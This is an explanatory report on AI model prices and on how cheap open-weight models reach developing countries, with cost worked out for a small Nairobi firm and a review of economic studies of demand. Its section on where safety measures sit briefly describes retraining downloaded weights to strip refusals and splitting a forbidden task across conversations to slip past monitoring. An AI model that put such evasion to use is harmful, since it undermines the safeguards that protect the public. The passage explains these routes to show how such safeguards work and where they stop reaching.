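# AI prices and the spread of cheap open-weight models in developing countries

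## How people get access to AI models, and where the safety measures sit

Open-weight AI models are models that anyone can download and run. The cheapest capable ones come mostly from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and many firms in developing countries (low- and middle-income countries) now build on them. The best-known American models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed, which means they run only on servers that their developers control or license. The difference affects what users pay. It also affects safety, because much of what developers do to prevent misuse happens on those servers, which downloaded copies don't use.

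### Weights, tokens and inference

A model of this kind is a network of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research that more than 100 experts contributed to. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and change it.

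Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference, and each answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. Models process text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and sellers usually bill by the token. The charge for a request is the number of tokens sent times the input price, plus the number of tokens returned times the output price. Summarising a long contract therefore costs more than summarising a letter. A "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, uses more tokens on the same question than a model that answers directly, so it can cost more even if its price per token is lower. In Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026), Michael Michie, who heads the AI start-up EverseTech in Kenya, says that Chinese models complete some tasks with fewer tokens,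 though this is one businessman's impression, published by a Chinese state news agency.

Most people use AI models as part of a larger system. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that checks content. A person who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the system around it.

Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. The developer publishes the weights but usually withholds the training data and the code that produced them, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it. Licences vary. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence requires deployments with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. When someone trains a published model further and releases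 the result, the new model is called a derivative. One example is Sunflower, a multilingual model from Uganda based on Alibaba's Qwen 3, as Munga notes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026). With a closed model, the provider decides how much of this adaptation to allow.

### Four ways to a model

Suppose a software firm in Nairobi with six employees needs an AI model for the tool it sells to law offices for summarizing contracts and land records.

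The quickest way to get access to an AI model is through a chat app. An employee opens ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek's app and pastes in a contract. The firm can use a free plan or pay the developer a subscription. The developer receives every message and can close the account. According to its *Transparency Hub* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal. Grounds for a ban include breaking its rules on which countries it serves, so the total is not a count of dangerous users.

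To put a model inside its own product, the firm needs an API rather than an app. An API is a connection through which the firm's software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. With the API of a closed model, the firm pays the developer by the token and recovers the money from the law offices. The firm's software sends the contracts to the developer. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer agrees. By default, however, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, but must then make sure that their own users follow the rules. Eligible customers can also choose among ten regions for storing their data, none of them in Africa.

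The developer can end the firm's access, and so can a government with power over the developer. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone after a US export-control order (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026).

With an open-weight model, the firm can choose among hosts, which are companies that run the model on their own servers and sell access through an API, usually by the token. Many hosts can sell the same model, and a marketplace such as OpenRouter offers about 400 models through one account. The firm pays the host, and the model's developer may earn nothing from the sale. The host handles the contracts and can refuse to serve the firm, but the firm can then use the same weights through another host. How much freedom this gives the firm depends on who the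 hosts are. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in the region (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). A firm that builds on such a service has replaced its dependence on one foreign company with dependence on another.

Finally, the firm can download the weights and run them on its own hardware, paying for machines, electricity and someone to maintain them, but no fee per token. Nobody outside the firm sees the contracts or can switch the model off remotely. The obstacle is the hardware. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each fill about 670 gigabytes of memory, so it needs a server with several graphics processors (GPUs), the specialised chips that do most AI computing. R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, which saves computation, but all of them must still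 be in memory. Michie told Xinhua that GPUs are in short supply in Kenya. Small models need much less memory. Alibaba's Qwen3 family starts at 0.6 billion weights, and models of around one billion can run on a phone. The firm could also rent a bare machine in a data centre and load the weights onto it, though the machine's owner can then end the rental. In either case, an idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one, so a firm with few customers may pay less by using a host, even though the weights are free.

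### Where the safety measures sit

Some safety measures are in the weights. A developer can remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training data. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples and human ratings that favour refusing dangerous requests. It also tests jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round refusals, and trains the model to resist them. These built-in safeguards are included when someone downloads the model, so the Nairobi firm's private copy will ordinarily refuse to explain how to make a bomb even when it is offline.

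Someone with a model's weights can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests, and researchers have shown this many times. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack both the skill and the incentive to do this, and worry instead about the few who are highly motivated. Careful selection of training data holds up better against such retraining. In one result they cite, it was ten times as effective as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also leave the model without some useful knowledge.

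The other measures, called service-side safeguards, run on the provider's servers and do not come with the download. A filter checks the user's prompt and can block it. If the model writes an answer, another filter can check that. The provider may also log the exchange and use monitoring software to look for patterns across the account's activity. This can reveal misuse that the model alone would miss. For example, a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, so the model answers each one without access to the others. A provider with logs may be able to connect them, although some misuse still escapes. If the provider finds abuse, it can ban the account. It can also release a new model to a small group first and widen access as it learns what goes wrong.

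In the table, "Yes" means that the developer can apply the safety measure on that access route. Developers differ considerably in whether they apply these measures and how well.

| Safety measure | Chat app | API of a closed model | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone has retrained the model | Yes, unless someone has retrained the model |
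| Filters on prompts and answers | Yes | Yes | Only if the host runs them | Only if the firm runs them |
| Monitoring for misuse | Yes | Yes, with exemptions for approved customers | Only if the host does it | Only by the firm itself |
| Account bans | Yes | Yes | By the host, but other hosts remain | No |
| Staged access | Yes | Yes | Only before the weights are public | Only before the weights are public |

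Only the host's column is uncertain. A host has the servers, the logs and the customer's account, so it could do nearly everything that a closed developer does. However, filters need extra computing power, and a host whose rivals sell the same weights can compete on little besides price and speed. This gives hosts a reason to leave filters out, though it does not prove that they do.

If Anthropic or OpenAI finds a flaw in its model, it can fix the model on its own servers, and every user gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but cannot make anyone install it or recall copies already downloaded. Download sites can remove a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues judge that this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

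### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek is the name of a company, its chat app and its models. A lawyer in Nairobi who installs the app is using a service hosted in China rather than running open weights, much as a ChatGPT user relies on a service hosted by an American company. Under DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company in Hangzhou collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China, and may use it to train its models.

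DeepSeek also sells an API, which is a hosted service too. Under DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2025), customers may have to pay in advance, and the company can suspend or close an account without notice if the customer breaches the terms. DeepSeek does not guarantee that the service will stay available in any given country, and mainland Chinese law governs disputes. The terms also make the customer responsible for managing its end users' behaviour, so the Nairobi firm takes on much of the work of preventing misuse if it uses the API.

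If the firm instead runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, Christakis explains in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, its data no longer flows to China. This ends its exposure to Chinese disclosure law and to DeepSeek's own security lapses, such as the database with over a million lines of chat histories and API secrets that a security firm found open to the public in January 2025. Problems in the weights themselves remain, including weak resistance to jailbreaks and a tilt towards Chinese government positions on some subjects. Self-hosting also adds the risk of downloading an unsafe derivative of the model. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face, the main download site for models, returns more than 1,000 derivatives, and the security company Protect AI found that some could run arbitrary code on the user's machine as they loaded. It found no such fault in DeepSeek's official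 weights.

The distinction affects what a regulator can do. In South Korea, a rich country, DeepSeek suspended its app when the privacy regulator objected, let users keep their data out of training, and resumed service within ten weeks. Pressure on the company could not have changed copies of the model that people had already downloaded. The distinction also affects how to read the evidence on adoption. The number of people who use DeepSeek's app doesn't show how many firms run its weights, and the number of downloads doesn't show how much the downloaded copies are used. Meinhardt and colleagues expect many users of Chinese models to go through the developers' own apps and APIs, even though the weights are free to download. They add that no central source of data covers use outside those channels.

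### Price and protection

One question is how much price determines which model people and firms in developing countries use. Economists measure the response to price by its elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If a price falls by 10 percent and purchases rise by 20 percent, the elasticity is −2. Elasticity is hard to measure here because cheap models differ from expensive ones in more than price. The Nairobi firm might choose Qwen because it costs less, or because it can retrain the model on Kenyan land law, keep clients' papers in the office, or keep working if an American company closes its account. A firm that chose Qwen for reasons other than price might not return to closed models if they became cheaper.

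The other is how the choice affects safety. A safety measure's reach is the share of AI use it applies to. Suppose that 60 of every 100 requests go through services with filters. If 20 of those 60 move to unfiltered models because the filtered ones have become more expensive or unavailable, the filters' reach falls to 40 percent. This movement from a more protected model to a less protected one is called displacement. Reach also falls, to 43 percent, if nobody moves but cheap models bring in 40 new unfiltered requests, although no existing user has lost any protection. Reach over harmful use matters most, and it may not follow the general pattern, because people who intend harm have a reason to avoid monitoring at any price. How far does price push people towards models without these protections, and how much harmful use do the protections still reach?

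## What price records show

Price records for AI models track two prices. The first is the list price, which a seller charges per million tokens of input or output. The second is the lowest price at which any model available at the time reaches a fixed level of performance, such as a certain score on a set of science questions. The two can move in opposite directions, since a developer may charge more for its newest model while last year's level of performance gets cheaper. The Nairobi firm mostly needs the second price, because it is looking for the cheapest model that summarises contracts well enough.

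### How fast prices have fallen

In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI published an early estimate of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance was falling. It chose performance levels that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For each level, it fitted a trend line to the prices of cheaper models that later matched it. GPT-4, for example, scored 33 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat that score at $0.12 per million tokens. The trend line for this level shows the price falling 40-fold per year. Across all the levels, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

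The 900-fold figure is extrapolated from four models released within seven months in 2024, when the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12. Epoch AI warned that the steepest falls were also the most recent and might not persist.

A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with this by working out what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They took token counts from Epoch AI and historical token prices from archived web pages of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and always used the cheapest seller. They then dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. To the rest they fitted an equation of the form

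log(price) = a + b × performance + c × time

where c gives the speed at which the price changes when performance stays the same. Prices fell about 5-fold per year on the science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. On a test of repairing real software the estimate was again about 5-fold, but it rested on 13 data points, and its margin of error was wide enough to include no fall at all.

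The savings went mostly to people who needed strong models. Prices fell 31-fold per year for models in the highest band of science scores, but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. A firm with simple tasks has therefore gained much less than the headline numbers suggest.

Meanwhile, the best models became more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of record performance rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year, although each trend is based on five to seven models. The record-setting models were larger and wrote out longer reasoning. If token prices fall 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues worry that only people and organisations with large budgets could have access to the best models.

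List prices have fallen more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected about 60 prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into tiers by input price, and estimated that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (under $0.50 per million input tokens), every 1.55 years for mid-tier models and every 3.59 years for flagships (over $5). Halving every 1.10 years means a fall of 47 percent per year, whereas a 5-fold fall is 80 percent. Much of the difference is because Du does not hold performance constant, so a new economy model may cost as much as the old one and do far more.

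Du's curves also fit the data poorly, explaining 19 percent of the variation in economy prices, 31 percent in mid-tier prices and 3 percent in flagship prices. The flagship half-life is therefore close to meaningless. Defining the tiers by price is also a problem, because a model that gets cheap enough changes tier. Du also counts GPT-4 as a flagship in one place and as the start of the mid-tier trend in another. It seems safe to conclude that cheap models have kept getting cheaper and that flagship prices have followed no regular trend.

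The price buyers pay per token has hardly changed. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) weighted prices by the amounts that customers bought on OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access. Through 2025, these customers paid about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. They chose better models over smaller bills, and the median score of the models they used rose by almost half over the year. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and the averages combine rich and poor countries.

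### The 90 percent discount

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how the input prices of 152 models depended on their scores on an index of eight benchmarks and on whether their weights were open. At the same score, open-weight models had input prices 87 percent lower than closed models. The estimate ranges from about 85 to 91 percent depending on what else they adjust for, such as a model's age, its developer and the length of text it can take in. They round the figure to 90 percent.

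Closed models still kept most of the business on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences that matter to buyers, or that buyers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poor customer support. The comparison uses prices per token, so it overstates the price advantage of open models that write longer answers. It also dates from December 2025, before a year of large price changes for both open and closed models.

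### Prices in late 2026

Flagship prices rose in 2026 because developers added a more expensive tier, and then fell part of the way back. Anthropic's Opus models have cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens since Opus 4.5, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. That year Anthropic added a more capable line, Fable, at twice the price of Opus. In November it cut Fable's price by a fifth, to $8 and $40, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, while its older GPT-5.3 costs $1.75 and $14. Fable and Astra both still cost less than Opus 4.1, which was priced at $15 and $75 in 2025.

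Prices for the cheapest closed models fell steeply. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model at the time, by about 80 percent, to $0.20 and $1.20. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes growing pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI lists Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same price, a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 costs, according to LMMarketCap's *Anthropic API Pricing*.

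DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, three months after announcing a permanent 75 percent discount on API access to its V4 models. The discount had set off a price war in China, according to Jiang (2026) in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. In August, the price of a million output tokens from its smaller model, V4 Flash, rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times, according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. The peak hours are 9 to 12 and 14 to 18 Beijing time. The second period is 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Nairobi, so a firm there would pay the peak rate for half its working day.

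The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens. DeepSeek's own prices are the off-peak ones, which double at peak hours.

| Model | Seller | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
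| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.18 |

The V4 Pro figures are converted from yuan prices in *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The V4.1 Flash figures come from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). Doubleword, a host that mainly handles non-urgent work, publishes its own prices.

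The discount seems to persist among models near the top in capability. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro came close to Claude Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens. V4 Pro costs 96 percent less off-peak and 92 percent less at peak. A developer's tests of its own model are weak evidence of equal quality, but the price gap is so wide that V4 Pro could be considerably worse and still be better value for many jobs.

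Among the cheapest models, the discount for open weights has largely disappeared. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost slightly less than DeepSeek charges for V4.1 Flash, though some other hosts offer V4.1 Flash for less than either, and the models may differ in quality. A firm that wants a very cheap model no longer has to choose an open-weight one. The cheap closed models run on servers where their developers can filter and monitor use. If competition from open models caused the price cuts on closed models, it may have helped keep some customers on services with these safeguards.

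Open-weight prices are also unstable. On OpenRouter, the output price of V4 Flash rose from $0.13 to $1.32 on 26 October and was down to $0.24 two days later, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026). Since $1.32 is DeepSeek's own peak price, the jump probably came from OpenRouter quoting a different host's price, and a buyer who chose a host by hand might have avoided it. Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 that, weighted by use, open-weight models had a 10.5 percent chance of a price change in a given week, compared with 0.9 percent for closed models. A firm that sells its tool at a fixed monthly fee has to allow for such changes.

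### Why open-weight models are cheap

Open-weight models are cheap partly because of efficient design. Many use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which divides the network into sections and uses only a few for each token. V4 Flash has 284 billion weights but uses 13 billion per token, less than 5 percent. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 such models offered much of the best value at moderate and high scores, while conventional designs remained cheaper at the lowest accuracy. They add that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

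They attribute about a 3-fold fall in price per year to better algorithms, based on the trend for open-weight models, where profit margins are thin, after removing the 30 percent annual fall in hardware costs. The estimate is quite uncertain. The 90 percent range for the science questions is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses the estimate, notes that it depends strongly on the score level. These gains should last because the methods are widely known. But closed developers can use the same methods, so the gains can't explain much of the gap between open and closed models.

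Competition among hosts explains more of that gap. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. At least ten hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models, while most closed models had one seller. A host that serves downloaded weights also has no training costs to recover, so its price only needs to cover machines, power and staff. This is why Doubleword can sell V4 Flash for $0.18 while DeepSeek charges $0.66 or more for the same weights.

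Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one. It lets a developer reach a given quality with a model that is cheaper to run, without repeating all the research behind the original. Gundlach and colleagues mention it as one possible reason prices fell fastest at high performance levels, though they don't measure its effect. Closed developers also distil their own large models. A developer that distils another developer's model needs continued access to its output, which the owner has good reason to cut off.

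Subsidy is the hardest cause to assess, because developers do not publish what it costs them to serve a model. Some low prices are plainly promotional, which is why Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a price of zero. DeepSeek's 75 percent discount may also have been a subsidy, or it may have reflected real savings, and the later increase doesn't show which. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the peak rates with electricity pricing, which steers customers away from the busiest hours. An analyst told 北京商报 that the increase was one way to keep the service usable as demand grew. Both explanations imply that DeepSeek was short of computing capacity at the old price.

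Of these causes, subsidy and distillation from other companies' models look the least likely to last. Competition among hosts will last only as long as developers continue to publish weights, but models already released would remain available if a developer stopped. After DeepSeek raised its prices, customers could still buy V4 Flash from other hosts for less than DeepSeek's old price. If DeepSeek did not publish the weights of its next model, customers would still have cheap access to V4 Flash, though it would slowly fall behind newer models.

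### A monthly bill in Nairobi

Suppose the Nairobi firm's tool produces 300 million output tokens a month, enough for 300,000 summaries of 1,000 tokens each. At $0.28 per million tokens, which DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash until August 2026, the output costs $84. At $25 per million, the price of Claude Opus 5, it costs $7,500. At late-2026 prices, the same output costs $54 from Doubleword, $150 from GPT-6 Luna, $180 to $360 from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and $12,000 from Claude Fable 5.2.

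How much price matters depends on volume. A firm with a few law offices as customers might produce 3,000 summaries a month, at a total cost of either 84 cents or $75. It could reasonably pay the $75 for somewhat better summaries. Price becomes decisive for products with many users who each pay little.

The firm also pays for input. If each contract is ten times as long as its summary, the input comes to 3 billion tokens, which cost $15,000 with Opus 5 and $270 with V4 Flash from Doubleword. Discounts can reduce these amounts. OpenAI takes 30 to 40 percent off the price of several models if the customer can wait two to eight hours for the answer, and charges a twentieth of the normal price for input that GPT-6.2 Astra has recently processed.

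The price of processing a text also depends on its language. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list, and the customer pays for each one. Developers compile the list from strings that are common in a large sample of text, which is usually mostly English. Common English words are therefore often a single token, while words in Swahili or Amharic may break into several. If a summary takes twice as many tokens in Swahili as in English, the bill rises from $84 to $168 with the cheap model and from $7,500 to $15,000 with the expensive one. The difference in dollars doubles, though the ratio stays the same. Kenyan contracts in English would avoid this extra cost. For other languages it varies with the tokenizer, so the firm should count tokens on its own documents before it compares prices.

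Models also differ in how many tokens they use for a task. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish work in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, which lowers the cost per task below what the list price suggests. If the cheap model in the example writes three times as much to produce the same Swahili summary, its bill rises from $168 to $504. At the old DeepSeek price, it would have to use 89 times as many tokens to cost as much as Opus 5, and at the new peak price, 19 times as many. It no longer has a price advantage over GPT-6 Luna, even if both models use the same number of tokens.

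Sellers charge about the same in dollars everywhere, so AI costs more relative to wages in poorer countries. If an employee in Nairobi costs the firm $600 a month, the Swahili summaries cost less than one monthly salary with the cheap model ($504) and 25 monthly salaries with the expensive one ($15,000). In a country where the same employee costs $9,000 a month, the expensive model costs less than two monthly salaries. When the local currency falls against the dollar, the price rises further relative to local wages.

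Low wages also make a cheap model's mistakes less expensive to correct. In the original example, Opus 5 costs about 2.5 cents more per summary, which pays for about 25 seconds of an employee's time at a wage of $600 a month. Opus 5 is worth the extra money only if it saves more than that in checking and correction. At $9,000 a month, saving two seconds would be enough. Firms that want the same quality can therefore sensibly choose different models, and those in poorer countries have more reason to choose the cheap one.

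### When owning hardware pays

The firm could also run the weights on its own machine. Whether this saves money depends mainly on utilisation, the share of the machine's capacity that the firm actually uses. Owning is cheaper than buying tokens from a host when

u > (H/m + S + 730 × k × e) / (Q × p)

Here u is utilisation, H is the price of the hardware, m is the number of months it lasts, and S is the monthly cost of staff and maintenance. The machine draws k kilowatts, including cooling, for the 730 hours in a month, and electricity costs e dollars per kilowatt-hour. Q is how many million tokens the machine could produce in a month at full load, and p is the host's price per million tokens.

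For illustration, suppose a server costs $240,000, lasts 48 months and draws 10 kilowatts, with electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and upkeep at $1,500 a month. The monthly cost is $5,000 for the server, $1,500 for upkeep and $1,460 for electricity, or $7,960 in total. If the server can produce 13 billion tokens a month, it has to be busy more than 46 percent of the time to cost less per token than a host that charges $1.32 per million. It can't match a price of $0.60, because it would have to be busy 102 percent of the time. The firm's 300 million tokens a month would keep it busy 2.3 percent of the time, and each million would cost about $26.50, slightly more than with Opus 5.

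Conditions in many developing countries push the threshold higher. Import duties raise H, expensive loans add to the monthly cost, and a firm with frequent power cuts needs a generator or loses working hours. Renting a whole machine by the hour replaces the hardware and power terms with a rental fee. This helps if the firm can save up its work, run it in one batch and return the machine.

Even with a small model, owning hardware may cost the firm more than using a host. A $2,000 computer that lasts three years and draws 0.4 kilowatts costs about $114 a month, excluding labor. If it can produce the firm's 300 million tokens a month with a small model, each million costs $0.38. Du found hosts selling access to the smallest models for $0.01 per million. A host keeps its machines busy by serving many customers, which a six-person firm cannot do. The firm would need a reason other than cost to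 own hardware, such as confidentiality or an unreliable internet connection. If firms like this one choose mainly on price, most of their use of open-weight models will run through hosts, where someone could at least apply filters.

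## What firms' purchases show about price

Whether a firm chooses its AI model mainly on price depends on how much a better answer is worth to it. A simple theoretical model predicts when price will be the main factor, and firms' purchase records provide a rough test of that prediction.

### When the expensive model is worth the money

Suppose a firm has a batch of contracts to summarise, and a perfect set of summaries would be worth v dollars to it. An AI model of quality q delivers the share q of that value at a price p, so the firm gains q × v − p. The expensive model is the better buy when

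v > (difference in price) / (difference in quality)

Suppose the expensive model costs $10 per batch and has a quality of 1.0, while the cheap one costs $1 and has a quality of 0.9. Dividing the $9 price gap by the 0.1 quality gap gives a threshold of $90, above which the expensive model is the better buy. A firm that values the batch at $200 gains $190 with the expensive model and $179 with the cheap one. A firm that values it at $40 gains $30 with the expensive model and $35 with the cheap one. If the firm values the batch at less than about $1.11, the cheap model's work is worth less than its price, and the firm buys nothing.

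Lower revenue per task moves a market towards the cheap model. For example, if a batch is worth $60, $100, $150, $200 and $300 to five firms in a rich country, four of them buy the expensive model. If the same work brings in a fifth as much in Nairobi, the values there are $12, $20, $30, $40 and $60, and all five firms buy the cheap model. The Nairobi firms care about quality as much as those in the rich country, but their customers pay too little to cover the cost of higher quality.

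The effect of a price cut depends on which model gets cheaper. If the expensive model's price falls from $10 to $5, the threshold falls from $90 to $40. If the cheap model's price falls from $1 to 50 cents, the threshold rises only to $95, but the value below which firms buy nothing falls by half, to about 56 cents. Cutting the cheap model's price may therefore bring in many new users while drawing few away from the expensive one.

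The calculation assumes that a bad summary has no value but does no harm. However, a summary that misses a clause in a land contract could cost the client money. If each failure costs as much as a success earns, the quality gap counts double and the threshold drops to $45, so more firms should pay for the better model.

### How closed sellers respond to open rivals

The threshold also depends on what the closed seller does when a cheap rival appears. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, start with a single seller whose customers differ both in how much they value each task (w) and in how many tasks they have (s). With a standard assumption about diminishing returns to tokens, these combine into one number:

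θ = w × s^(1 − α − β)

Here α and β measure how strongly the quality of the work responds to extra input and output tokens. If α and β add up to 0.5, a customer with w = 0.8 and s = 0.25 has the same θ, 0.4, as one with w = 0.4 and s = 1. Both use the same number of tokens when tokens sell at cost. The seller therefore doesn't have to know what its customers do with the model. It can offer plans of different sizes and let customers choose among them.

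Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin add competition from open models in a later paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025). In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin explains that users with low-value work take the open model, users with high-value work stay with the closed seller, and the seller does best by cutting prices for those in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between the two. Cutting prices for high-value users would lose revenue from customers who were staying anyway.

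OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 fit this theory only in part. In July it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, by 20 percent and left the price of Sol, the most powerful version, unchanged, as Axios reported. But it also cut the price of Luna, the cheapest, by 80 percent. Three weeks later it reduced Sol's price too, by 20 percent for input and a third for output, in a promotion that was to last at least until late November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). So OpenAI made its largest cut for the customers whom the theory expects a closed seller to lose. Competition may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also pointed to engineering work that lowered the cost of serving the model by 20 percent and made generating tokens more than 15 percent more efficient. Savings of that size could cover Terra's cut but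 not Luna's.

### Measuring the response to price

Good models cost more than bad ones and also attract more customers. A plain comparison of price and use therefore makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues got round this by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. Since the weights are identical, a better model can't be the reason that one host sells more than another. Their equation is, in simplified form,

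log(tokens sold) = b × log(price) + c × (speed, delay and context length) + fixed effects

where b is the elasticity. The fixed effects remove anything that affects all hosts of a model on a given day, such as a burst of publicity, and anything constant about one host, such as its reputation. What remains is the daily movement of a host's price relative to the others'. Closed models drop out, because their prices hardly differ between sellers.

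From 32,539 daily observations, they estimate an elasticity of −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 11 percent more. Their standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to −1.5. Without a control for which model the host is selling, the estimate is only −0.55, so a plain comparison can understate the effect of price by about half.

Whether the elasticity is slightly beyond −1 or slightly short of it matters because of the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource when it becomes cheaper to use. The paradox requires an elasticity beyond −1. Demirer and colleagues' estimate is slightly beyond −1, but they think the paradox is unlikely in the short run because much of a host's extra business comes from other hosts. If a host cuts its price and gains 11 requests that another host loses, demand for the first host has responded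 strongly but total AI use hasn't changed. The response could be larger over several years, since firms need time to work out what to use AI for.

An elasticity near one is low for sellers of identical weights. Some hosts differ in speed by a factor of more than five for the same model, but many customers still don't seem to shop around. Some of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host based partly on price when customers don't name one. The estimate also doesn't cover the choice that matters most for safety, between an open-weight model and a closed one.

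Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) report a far weaker relationship in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, and they conclude that demand is fairly insensitive to price. But this estimate compares different models, so it can't show what would happen if one of them became cheaper. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 37 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small and ageing model from Alibaba, and had about 8,500 times the use, but that doesn't mean Alibaba could attract more use by raising its price.

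The closest thing to an estimate of switching between open and closed models comes from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a paper by a New York University student that uses weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models almost never changed, so Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and tracked the average price customers paid for each. When one group's price rises by 10 percent, use of another group rises by about 1.3 percent if both are open or both are closed, and by less than 0.1 percent if one is open and the other is closed.

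If that is right, modest price changes move very few customers between closed and open models. But a group's average price also falls when its customers shift towards its cheaper models, so part of the apparent price change is really a change in demand. Lisk corrects for this statistically using the number and quality of rival models, which works only if these affect demand solely through price. The divide could also reflect something associated with openness, such as the kind of work people give each type of model.

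Lisk's estimate of a group's own-price elasticity, −0.78, is less reliable because it assumes that the whole market is twice the size of what OpenRouter handles. With a multiple of 1.5 the elasticity becomes −1.10, and with a multiple of 3 the calculation fails. An elasticity smaller than one in magnitude would mean that sellers could earn more by charging more. Lisk suggests that they may be holding prices down to attract customers who will later find it costly to leave. Toulouse School of Economics similarly interprets the simple per-token prices of closed APIs as a sign that developers are putting growth ahead of profit. If so, today's closed-model prices aren't a reliable guide to what the Nairobi firm would pay after building its product on one of these models.

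### A 90 percent price cut

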